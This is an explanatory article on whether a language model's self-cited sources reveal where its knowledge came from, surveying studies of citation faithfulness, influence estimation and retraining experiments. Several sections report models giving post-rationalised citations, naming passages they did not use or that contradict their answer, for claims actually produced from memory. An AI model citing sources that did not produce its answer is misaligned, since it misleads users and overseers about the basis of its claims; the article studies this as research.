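# Whether a language model's self-citation reveals the causal origin of its knowledge

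## What a language model does when it names its source

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer factual questions. When asked where an answer comes from, a chatbot may give the title of an article, book or web page. If the model produces that title without looking anything up, the title is a self-citation.

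Readers tend to treat a language model's self-citation like a footnote that shows where the writer got the information. Whether they are right depends on how the model learned the information and the title it cites, both of which happened during training.

### Pretraining and parametric knowledge

Developers train a language model in stages, of which pretraining is the first and by far the largest. The training program feeds the model documents cut into tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the program tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as it can:

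loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. After each batch of documents, the program computes the gradient of the loss (roughly, which way each weight would have to move to make the loss smaller) and shifts the weights a small step in that direction. Every document acts on the same weights, so no part of the model belongs to a page about bridges or to a recipe for soup. The loss also has no term for where a text came from. Information about a page's source, such as its title, affects training only if it appears in the text, and the model learns to predict it like any other words.

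*Olmo 3* (2025) describes open models pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone, with no documents in its prompt. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a database, since the network reconstructs a fact each time it runs instead of fetching a stored record. Researchers usually measure parametric knowledge with closed-book questions, where the model sees only the question. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) points out that such a test shows what a model knows but not how it learned it.

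In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of partly trained models and added invented passages to the training data, including one about a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. In one condition, the model was trained on the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart; in another, it was trained on ten paraphrases. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to a key phrase from the passage. The probability jumped right after each exposure and then fell as training continued on other text, so knowledge built up through many small gains, each partly lost. Identical copies produced bigger jumps and faster forgetting than paraphrases, but the two conditions reached a similar level by the end of the run. If a model has been trained on several wordings of a fact, its knowledge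 of that fact therefore probably comes from several documents.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't require a model to record which documents it learned from. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) makes the stronger claim that current models don't keep a mapping from their text back to the documents behind it and generally can't recover one. The first part of this claim describes how the models work, but researchers studying self-citation hope to overturn the second.

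### Three ways to attach a source to an answer

Most of the citations that chatbot users see come from retrieval at answer time. A search program finds passages on the web or in a document collection and places them in the prompt, and the model writes its answer with them in view. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude cites pages from its search results, and OpenAI by default adds inline citations for URLs found by its web search. Retrieval can make citations more accurate. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) tested one model on a set of fact-checking claims and had it cite as it wrote. Its score for correct citations rose from 27% to 77% when it had retrieved documents to work from.

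A separate program can also search for sources after the model has answered. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that takes about four and a half seconds to find passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data of 3.2 billion documents. They warn that the matches "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, went beyond literal matches by training a program to rank documents by how well they support an answer. They tested it on nine models that they had further trained on a corpus built around 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. On average, the program placed a correct document in its top ten for 52% of answers, against 37% for the best ordinary search method, so finding a document that supports an answer is hard when the wording has changed. They treat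 which documents affected the model in training as a separate, causal question.

In self-citation, a language model generates both the answer and the name of its source from the same weights, token by token, without a retrieved passage or a second program. The name is therefore also parametric knowledge. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, call these citations internal, and those supplied by a search external. A citation is internal whether the model names the source from memory while it writes or in a second pass over a finished draft. Few researchers have studied self-citation. In a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, counted 126 approaches that draw on outside evidence and 25 that rely on the model's parameters, and most of those 25 only tested how well existing models do.

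Even with a retrieved document in its prompt, a model may answer from what it already knew. Experimenters can investigate which source it used because the relevant events happened only seconds earlier. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, let them answer, and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Before asking that second question, they edited the cache, which stores intermediate results for each token the model has read or written. They kept only runs that gave the expected answer and report without editing. Removing or swapping the document's part of the cache changed none of the reports. But when they copied in the question-and-answer part from a run with the same question and answer but a different document, every report switched to match that run.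 In this setting, the report therefore depends on a trace left from answering, though Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether that trace reflects the document the model used or only the evidence that was available.

A self-citation seems to describe learning that took place in training, perhaps trillions of tokens before training ended. The only trace of that learning available in the conversation is whatever the weights hold. An external search doesn't raise this problem, because the search program's choice of document isn't a claim about the model's past. Self-citation is the only case in which the model that learned the fact also appears to report where it learned it.

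### Two hypotheses

According to the origin hypothesis, a language model cites a document as the source of its knowledge because that document produced the knowledge. A document produced the knowledge if it is the causal origin or part of it. The causal origin is the training document, or set of documents, without which the model would not have the knowledge.

According to the label hypothesis, the model learned the fact from whatever documents contained it. It also learned to associate a document label (a title or code that developers attach to a document so the model can cite it) with text on that subject. When a user asks for a source, the model gives the label it associates with the fact's subject.

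Training on a document that contains both a fact and a source label changes the weights for both at once, so the event that taught the model the fact may also have tied the fact to the label. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, the first paper devoted to citation from memory. They argue that such citation should be more faithful to parametric knowledge than retrieval, because it is tied to the model itself. However, the training loss rewards the model for predicting the right label after the right text, and does so equally whether the model learned the fact from that text or already knew it.

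According to the label hypothesis, the model adds a source label afterwards, and its choice of label doesn't depend on where the fact came from. The label can still belong to a real document that states the fact, and that document may even be the causal origin. But if the hypothesis is right, the citation doesn't help a reader identify the origin in cases where the reader couldn't have guessed it. The hypothesis may also be true of some facts and false of others within a single model.

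### A bridge with four pages

Experimenters in this field favor invented facts because a model can't have learned them elsewhere. Suppose a local historian writes on web page A that the Ellerholt Bridge, an invented bridge, opened in 1911. Three other writers copy the year from A and restate it in their own words on pages B, C and D. All four pages go into a model's training data. Only B has a label, "Valley Crossings", and the data includes no title, address or author for the others. After training, a user asks the model when the bridge opened and what the source is.

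This imaginary model would probably answer "1911" and cite "Valley Crossings", since no other label has ever appeared alongside the bridge.

What it *should* cite is less clear. Someone who only wants to check the year can open B and find it there. A historian would want A, because the other three writers took the year from it. But A was only the first to be written. Training programs commonly shuffle their documents, so the model may have been trained on D first and A last, and if the developers had left out A, the model would still have learned the year from B, C and D. By the same reasoning, none of the other three is the causal origin on its own. If the developers had left out all four, the model would not know the year. As far as one can tell without retraining, the causal origin is all four pages or some subset of them, and the model has no label for that group.

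For each token, a training update raises the model's internal score for the correct continuation in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gave it. Suppose training reaches B last, when A, C and D have already brought "1911" to a probability of 0.95, while the model gives the first token of "Valley Crossings" a probability of 0.01. The increase is then proportional to 0.05 for the year and 0.99 for the label, about twenty times as large. Nearly everything the model will say about its source therefore comes from B, although B taught it very little about the bridge.

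Suppose the developers train the model again without B. It would very likely still answer "1911", because it would have three other pages to learn from, but it could no longer cite "Valley Crossings". An experimenter who looked only at the citation, and saw that it had disappeared, might wrongly conclude that the answer also depended on B.

### What the first experiments aimed at and what they scored

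Khalifa and colleagues described their aim in causal terms, saying that the model should cite the pretraining documents "from which it acquired its relevant parametric knowledge". They took an existing model and gave it continual pretraining (more training by the same next-word prediction) on labeled documents, then taught it to give a label with each answer. However, they scored "whether the cited document supports the question-answer pair", which they checked by seeing whether the model produced the label of the one correct document.

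This makes little difference in their own data, because they built the corpus from facts about imaginary people and put each fact in exactly one document. The only document that supports an answer is therefore also the only one the model could have learned it from. The score could not have distinguished the two hypotheses, but it could not have credited the wrong document either. It could in the Ellerholt Bridge case, where a scorer who asks for support will accept "Valley Crossings" even if B came last and the model learned almost nothing from it. A year earlier, in 2023, *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* had already distinguished sources that support an output from training sources whose absence would have changed it.

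Later work has kept the causal aim but still scores citations by whether they support the claim. Huang and colleagues, who moved from imaginary biographies to Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, write that internal citation may make it possible to trace outputs to training data. For long answers, they have another model judge whether the cited document entails the claim. For short ones, they compare the citation with a single reference document, and they caution that this may underestimate the true accuracy because another document may also entail the answer. That caution makes sense if a citation is meant to support a claim, but if it is meant to name the origin, another document that entails the answer might be the wrong one to cite.

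In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to tag each response with the "responsible dataset", so that developers could find where a model had learned bad behaviour. A tag counted as correct if it matched the dataset that the test question came from. One of their models got 95.9% right, but a small separate classifier, trained to sort finished responses by dataset, got 98.0% without access to the larger model's weights or training history. A program can therefore score highly on this test by recognising the kind of text it is given. Mo and colleagues do offer evidence that the model's tags reflect more than this. When they recast two of the datasets as multiple choice, with single-letter answers, the accuracy of the outside methods collapsed while the model's own tags stayed accurate. But the model still received the question, which can reveal the dataset even when the answer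 is a single letter.

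## Existing, supporting and causing: three standards for a citation

A reader can check whether a cited document exists by searching a library catalogue, and whether it supports the claim by reading it carefully. But reading can't show whether the document helped to produce the claim, and a self-citation reveals where a model's knowledge came from only if it did.

### Existence and support

The test for existence can be mechanical. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) passes a reference if its title matches a real indexed paper and at least one of its identifiers leads to that paper. GPT-5.5 passed in 75.8% of its responses, and in another 9.4% it gave a real title but no identifier that led to the paper. Mistral Small passed in 10.8%.

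A citation can point to a real document that doesn't contain what is attributed to it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces an example from a court filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real decision from 2003, for a quotation about a lawyer's "nondelegable" duty to supervise. The case name, volume and page are correct, but the quotation isn't in the decision. Language models don't reliably catch such errors. Verma gave fourteen model configurations a legal passage together with the text it cited. They detected at least 93% of citations to the wrong case, but in court opinions they detected only 37 to 61% of citations to the wrong page of the right case, because they tended to accept any page on the same topic.

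*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defined support more exactly. A source P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s" at some chosen level of confidence. The claim must first make sense on its own, so "he was 25 years old" has to become "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports this claim without stating his age, because the reader can calculate it. Support doesn't guarantee truth, since a page with the wrong date of birth would support the wrong age.

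### Cause

Whether a source supports a sentence depends only on the two texts. As *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* points out, if a different model produced the same sentence, the same sources would support it. Suppose a fifth writer publishes a page about the Ellerholt Bridge a week after training ends, and gives 1911 as the opening year. The page exists and supports the model's answer, but it can't have caused that answer.

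*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions* defines whether a training document caused an answer by comparing the model with a second one trained on the same data minus that document. One version compares how well the two models predict the answer, and another compares what they answer. Suppose the original model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the second model answers "at least 3,000 kilometers", it doesn't make the original claim, so the missing document contributed to that claim. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", it makes the same claim, so the document didn't contribute in this sense, even if the prediction score has changed. A user who asks for the source of a fact presumably cares about the fact and not its wording, so comparing answers suits citations better.

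A document can also cause a claim that it doesn't support. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of short exchanges about the location of "City 50337", such as its distance from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris, though it was unreliable on questions of this kind. One distance only places a city somewhere on a large circle, so no single exchange supports the answer, although the full set does. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports a more ordinary case, in which passages seemed to influence a factual answer only by making certain names or types of relation more familiar.

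A citation that named only causes could therefore be useless to someone who wants to check the claim. The usual definition of a faithful citation requires both support and cause.

### Faithful and post-rationalised citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, wrote that definition for retrieval-augmented generation. A citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if:

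- *a* is one of the retrieved documents;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knew the answer and cites the first document because it matches, the output is identical. That citation is correct but post-rationalised, because the document played no part in producing the answer. The model might also cite the nightlife document just because "Berlin" appears in it, and Wallat and colleagues, whose example this is, call that citation post-rationalised and wrong.

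These cases look the same in the outputs, so the experimenters altered the inputs. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave the model real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and it wrote answers with citations. They then copied a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long (such as "Emperor penguin"), appended it to a passage that the model hadn't cited for that statement, and ran the model again with the altered passage in the prompt. If the model repeated the statement and now cited the altered passage for it, they took this as a sign of post-rationalisation.

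This happened in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the altered passage was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations. The figure measures how often Command R+ cited passages containing planted text in prompts the experimenters had altered, not how often its everyday citations are post-rationalised. The experiment also used only one kind of planted text. A stray "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage doesn't support the answer, so the experiment detects unsupported citations like the one to the nightlife document. It would not detect a model that answered from memory and then carefully picked out a passage that did support its answer.

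### A controlled reproduction

The original experiment also lacked a measurement of how often the model would have cited the same passages with nothing planted in them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it in September 2026 with that control and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted four consecutive words from the model's own sentence and calculated:

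attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For passages that were relevant but uncited, the second term is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and because the model always chose its most probable next token, it would write its original answer again, which didn't cite that passage. For random passages, the second term had to be measured, and it was 17 citations in 7,625 runs.

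The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. If a scorer counts any citation of such a passage anywhere in the new answer, the rate without planted words is 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages from those the answer cited. The raw rate with planted words is 79 to 90%, so the attributable rate is negative, even though the raw rate alone would look like widespread post-rationalisation.

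The main results are for relevant but uncited passages. The table gives the percentage of claims whose citation moved to the passage with the planted words, for the base model and three search agents that other researchers trained from it.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
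| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

In one case from Natural Questions, the base model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

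For this kind of passage, the new control subtracts nothing, so it can't explain the difference between 57% and 14%. The two experiments used different models, prompts, planted words and scoring. Wallat and colleagues left out runs in which the statement didn't come back, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every run. In Khan and Bhuyan's data, the four words came back in 60 to 74% of answers even with nothing planted, so leaving out the answers without them would raise 14% to about 23% at most. Most of the gap probably comes from the model and the set-up, and neither figure holds for language models in general.

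The three agents had learned to search by reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. This training barely changed how often citations followed the planted words. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse than the base model. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had trained to run their own searches. Still, an improvement would have been surprising, because the reward didn't depend on which passage they cited.

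Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may just be following instructions. The prompt told it to answer using only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim. They did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation.

### Changing the fact instead of the citation

Planting words shows that a citation can change while the answer stays the same, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested that in *Cited but Unused*. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had relied on the passages. If it repeated the original, they concluded that it had answered from memory. In one example,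 every passage dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. The four larger models cited sources for 89% to 100% of these claims, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore did not indicate that the model had used its sources.

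The share of answers a model gives from memory depends on how far the experimenters moved the date. For one model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off, so some of what Abbas and colleagues measured is a sensible refusal to believe an absurd date. An editing error also raised the rates. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could read the true year in a heading. Correcting this cut one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

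Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with programs that judge whether a passage supports a claim, but the programs did no better than chance. They argue that this is inevitable, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but in their experiment the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory, and a competent checker should have detected the wrong year. The poor scores are therefore partly evidence that the checkers were weak.

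In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the computation behind citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the model on pairs of prompts that asked the same question, one with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and one with an irrelevant document. They then copied intermediate results from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's preference for starting a citation. That preference depended heavily on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer. The evidence comes from one model and very simple questions, but it resembles the pattern expected under the label hypothesis, in which a citation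 follows the subject of the claim, whatever the source of the answer.

### Deleting passages from the prompt

With retrieved documents, testing for cause is cheap. An experimenter deletes a passage from the prompt, leaves the weights alone and runs the model again. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned this into a training signal. Let C be all the sentences in the prompt's documents, E the sentences that the model cites, and r the statement it cites them for. They define two scores:

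necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The necessity score is high if the statement becomes much less probable once the cited sentences are gone. The sufficiency score is high if the cited sentences alone make the statement at least as probable as the full documents do. When the two are added, the term for the full documents cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

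The model only has to assign probabilities to the statement it has already written. For each statement, Chuang and colleagues sampled ten candidate citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the average citation score, which combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 77.5 on a set of long-document tasks. Training the model to prefer such citations, and then selecting among candidates again, raised it to 79.1. However, the score came from GPT-4o, which judged whether the cited sentences supported the statement. The reward measures cause, so the higher support score shows that cause and support often coincide when the documents are in the prompt, but it doesn't show how many of the new citations are faithful.

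Deletion can also miss a cause. Suppose a prompt contains pages B and C about the Ellerholt Bridge, and the model gives "1911" a probability of 0.95. If either page alone is enough for a probability of 0.94, the reward for citing B is log 0.94 − log 0.94, which is zero, even if the model took the year from B. The reward would also be zero if the model knew the year from training and ignored both pages. Abbas and colleagues found that the effect of deleting single passages was only a weak guide to which claims came from memory, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They argue that deletion measures how much a passage contributes to a claim's probability, not where the claim came from.

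### Why the test doesn't carry over to training documents

By analogy with the definition for retrieved documents, a faithful self-citation would name a document that was in the training data, supports the claim, and is at least part of the causal origin of the model's knowledge. A developer who has the training data can check the first two conditions by finding the document and reading it, but this doesn't show whether the model's knowledge came from it.

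Nobody can delete a document from finished weights as they would from a prompt, because passages in a prompt remain separate pieces of text, while all training documents change the same weights. Even a developer who had recorded exactly how page B changed the weights could not subtract that change to recover the model that would have existed without B, because the size and direction of every later change depend on the weights that earlier changes produced. The direct way to obtain that model is to train again without B. The retraining counterfactual is what the retrained model would say.

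If C in the SelfCite formulas stands for the training data instead of the prompt, computing log p(r | C without E) requires another training run for every set of documents E tested. The term log p(r | E) hardly makes sense, since a model trained only on a page about a bridge would not have learned enough English to answer a question about it. Planting words in a document or changing a date would also require retraining.

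The experiments with retrieved documents still give reason to doubt self-citations. Models sometimes cite passages they didn't use even when the text is in the prompt, and a self-citing model has only its weights to draw on. But these experiments can't measure how often self-citations are post-rationalised. If a model gives the same answer after the experimenter deletes every passage from the prompt, this shows that the model can produce the answer from its weights, but not which training documents the answer came from.

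## Retraining without the cited document

A developer can test whether a model learned the Ellerholt Bridge's opening year from page B by retraining the model without B and asking again. Researchers have removed single documents in very small experiments and, in larger ones, all the text they could find that supports a fact. None of their models gave citations, but the results show how far a model's knowledge depends on the documents that a correct citation would name.

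### The leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect is the change in a model's behaviour when a developer removes exactly one training document and retrains the model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as a difference:

effect of z = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

Here D is the training data, z is one document in it, and θ(D) is the weights that training on D produces. The function m turns those weights into a number, such as the probability that the model gives to "1911" when asked about the bridge. If the probability is 0.90 with page B in the data and 0.88 without it, B's effect is 0.02. If m records only whether the model answers "1911", B's effect is zero, because the model gives that answer whether or not B is in the data.

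The formula assumes that the same data always leads to the same weights, and in practice it doesn't. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the documents in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat θ(D) as a random quantity. One of the measures they define compares averages, with E standing for the average over training runs:

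mean effect of z = E[m(θ(D))] − E[m(θ(D without z))]

The table gives invented probabilities of "1911" from eight training runs, four with page B and four without.

| Seed | With B | Without B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | +0.04 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.88 | +0.02 |

A developer who tried only one seed could conclude that B matters a great deal (seed 3) or that it made the model worse (seed 2). The average over four seeds is also inconclusive. The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.086, so the standard error of their average is about 0.043, twice the size of the effect. Measuring the effect of this one page about a bridge with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 300 pairs of runs.

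According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), estimating one document's effect with a standard error of σ requires training a number of models that grows at least in proportion to 1/σ², so halving the error takes at least four times as many runs. For all n documents in a training set, the number grows as n/σ². Training some state-of-the-art models even once is out of reach for anyone outside industry, according to the same survey.

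*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) made this measurement on a small scale, using GPT2-small, a model with 124 million weights, and a training set of 1,024 text sequences. Li and colleagues picked 50 sequences at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences, which makes 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 runs. All runs with the same seed started from the same weights and took the text in the same order, and removing a sequence only shrank one batch from eight sequences to seven. These runs tested less than 5% of the training sequences, and testing all of them the same way would take 51,250 runs. Li and colleagues wanted the measurements in order to evaluate influence estimates, which use gradients to approximate the effect of removing a sequence without retraining the model.

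Averaging over seeds also changes the question a little. Someone who reads a self-citation wants to know where the knowledge of the particular model that produced it came from, but the mean effect describes all the models that the same procedure might have produced. Repeating the original run with the same seed but without B comes closer to answering the reader's question. However, removing B slightly alters every later update, so the two runs can diverge for reasons that have little to do with bridges.

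Averaging over training runs can also hide an effect. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. *f-INE* (2025) also stresses that influence scores are sensitive to the random seed and the order of the data, and it defines influence by how easily one can distinguish the results of training with an example from the results of training without it.

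### Filtering out the sentences that state a fact

Removing all the evidence for a fact should have a larger effect than removing one document, and a single retrained model can test hundreds of facts. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed for retraining by repeating only part of pretraining. They started from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through, and edited the next stretch of training data. In one study they looked for documents that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", and changed them so that the two no longer appeared together. They then trained the checkpoint on the edited data and compared the result with the original model.

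The edits only partly prevented the model from learning facts. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that this is still a causal effect, since removing one of several causes need not reduce accuracy to zero. But under their method the model keeps whatever it had learned before the checkpoint, which may include part of the fact.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by training every model from scratch. To test a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they gave the model three wordings of it and a list of possible answers, about 32 on average. They counted the fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings. They considered only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences, since a model could hardly have learned the others.

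For each fact that the model had learned, they deleted every sentence naming both entities, counting aliases and words such as "Polish" as names. They also deleted sentences naming just one of the two if that entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences. They kept sentences naming only a more common entity because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have distorted the whole corpus. The filter removed 0.61% of the sentences in their largest sample of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 1.20% of those in Wikipedia. They then trained a new model on the rest.

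Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points on Common Corpus (from 18.8% to 15.1%) and 3.2 points on Wikipedia (from 20.5% to 17.3%). The filter's effect looks larger in the underlying counts than in these percentages.

| Training data | Learned by the full model | Lost after filtering | Kept | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, 1.3 billion tokens | 73 | 40 (55%) | 33 | 12 |
| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 113 | 52 (46%) | 61 | 30 |
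| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 659 | 261 (40%) | 398 | 158 |

The model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus had learned 113 of 601 facts, and the filtered model lost 52 of them, or 46%. The headline figure understates this loss because it subtracts the 30 facts that only the filtered model got right, leaving a net loss of 22, and divides by all 601 facts, most of which the full model never knew. On Wikipedia, the net loss was 103 facts, but the filtered model lost 261, or 40% of what the full model had learned.

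Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out evidence only for facts the full model already got right, so the newly correct facts need an explanation. They think that removing a name also removes a competing answer. A model trained on few mentions of Warsaw is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to answer Prague. Chance may also have contributed, because the two models started from the same weights but were trained on their data in different orders, and each was trained only once. Some of the losses could be chance as well, particularly since a fact counted as lost if the filtered model got just one of the three wordings wrong.

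More than half the learned facts survived filtering and retraining in both of the larger models, which is the more striking result for self-citation. The same procedure was much more effective at removing a piece of grammar. When Sindlinger and colleagues used it on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, the model's accuracy at telling correct from incorrect uses fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

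### Removing every annotated document

Filters based on names may delete sentences that don't state the fact and leave others that do. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test, using a dataset that lists the training examples that state each fact. They further trained mT5-small, a pretrained model with 300 million weights, on about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples. They then chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before this training and right after it. The dataset lists 11,522 examples that state at least one of these facts, or about 230 per fact.

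Yu and colleagues removed all 11,522 examples that state the facts and trained the pretrained model again. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 9 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. They also tried removing the same number of examples chosen by influence estimates instead. With EK-FAC, the best published method they tried, accuracy fell by 30 points. With a modified version it fell by 46, although the examples that version chose included, on average, only 28% of those that state each fact. Two other methods, in their published form, caused drops of just 7 and 8 points. Still, the examples whose removal lowered accuracy most were mostly not the ones that state the facts.

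mT5-small may have partly learned these facts in pretraining. Yu and colleagues excluded any fact that the pretrained model answered correctly, but they checked only its top answer, and the correct one may have ranked second. Training on more than a million fill-in-the-blank examples also teaches a model how to answer this type of question, which could bring out facts learned in pretraining. In that case, the causal origin lies partly in pretraining documents, and Yu and colleagues removed only later examples.

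Their other measurements partly fit this explanation. Removing the examples chosen by the modified methods also reduced accuracy on other facts with the same relation, by 8 to 15 points. If a fact was about someone's birthplace, for example, answers about other people's birthplaces also became less accurate. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of these examples teach the general pattern of an answer as well as the evidence for one fact. The drop on the 50 chosen facts was about three times as large, so a general pattern can't account for all of it.

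To measure seed noise, Yu and colleagues also retrained models with eight new seeds and nothing removed. These models answered between 80% and 92% of the 50 facts correctly, and 86% on average. Changing the seed therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points, more than removing every example that states the facts did. Accuracy fell because the facts had been chosen from those that one particular run got right, and any single run gets some facts right by luck. Yu and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered one trained with the same seed. If they had compared it with the original model, which answered all 50 facts correctly by definition, they would have attributed the drop caused by the new seed to the removal.

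Sindlinger and colleagues had no such control, and they too chose facts that one run had learned. If their models forgot facts at the same 14% rate when retrained on unchanged data, chance alone would explain about 16 of the 52 losses on Common Corpus and 92 of the 261 on Wikipedia. These estimates are rough because the rate comes from a different model and test, but they suggest that the filter caused fewer of the losses than the raw counts imply.

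### Removing every mention of the subject

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested how much text an experimenter has to remove before a model loses a fact. They took a model pretrained on English and continued pretraining separate copies of it, one on the full Persian corpus of about 60 billion tokens and the others on reduced versions of that corpus. For each of 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, the models had to choose the right answer over four plausible alternatives in Persian.

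| Persian training data | Text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 26.0% |
| Full corpus | – | 46.6% |
| Without randomly chosen sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |

The baseline is the 26.0% scored by the English model, which had never been trained on Persian. Training on the full corpus added 20.6 points. Deleting the sentences that name both the subject and the object removed 6.6 of these points, about a third. Deleting every sentence that names the subject removed 14.2, more than two thirds. This stricter filter also removed far more text, but that doesn't explain the larger loss, because accuracy didn't fall in the random control, which removed nearly as much text but kept every sentence that named a subject or an object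 from the test.

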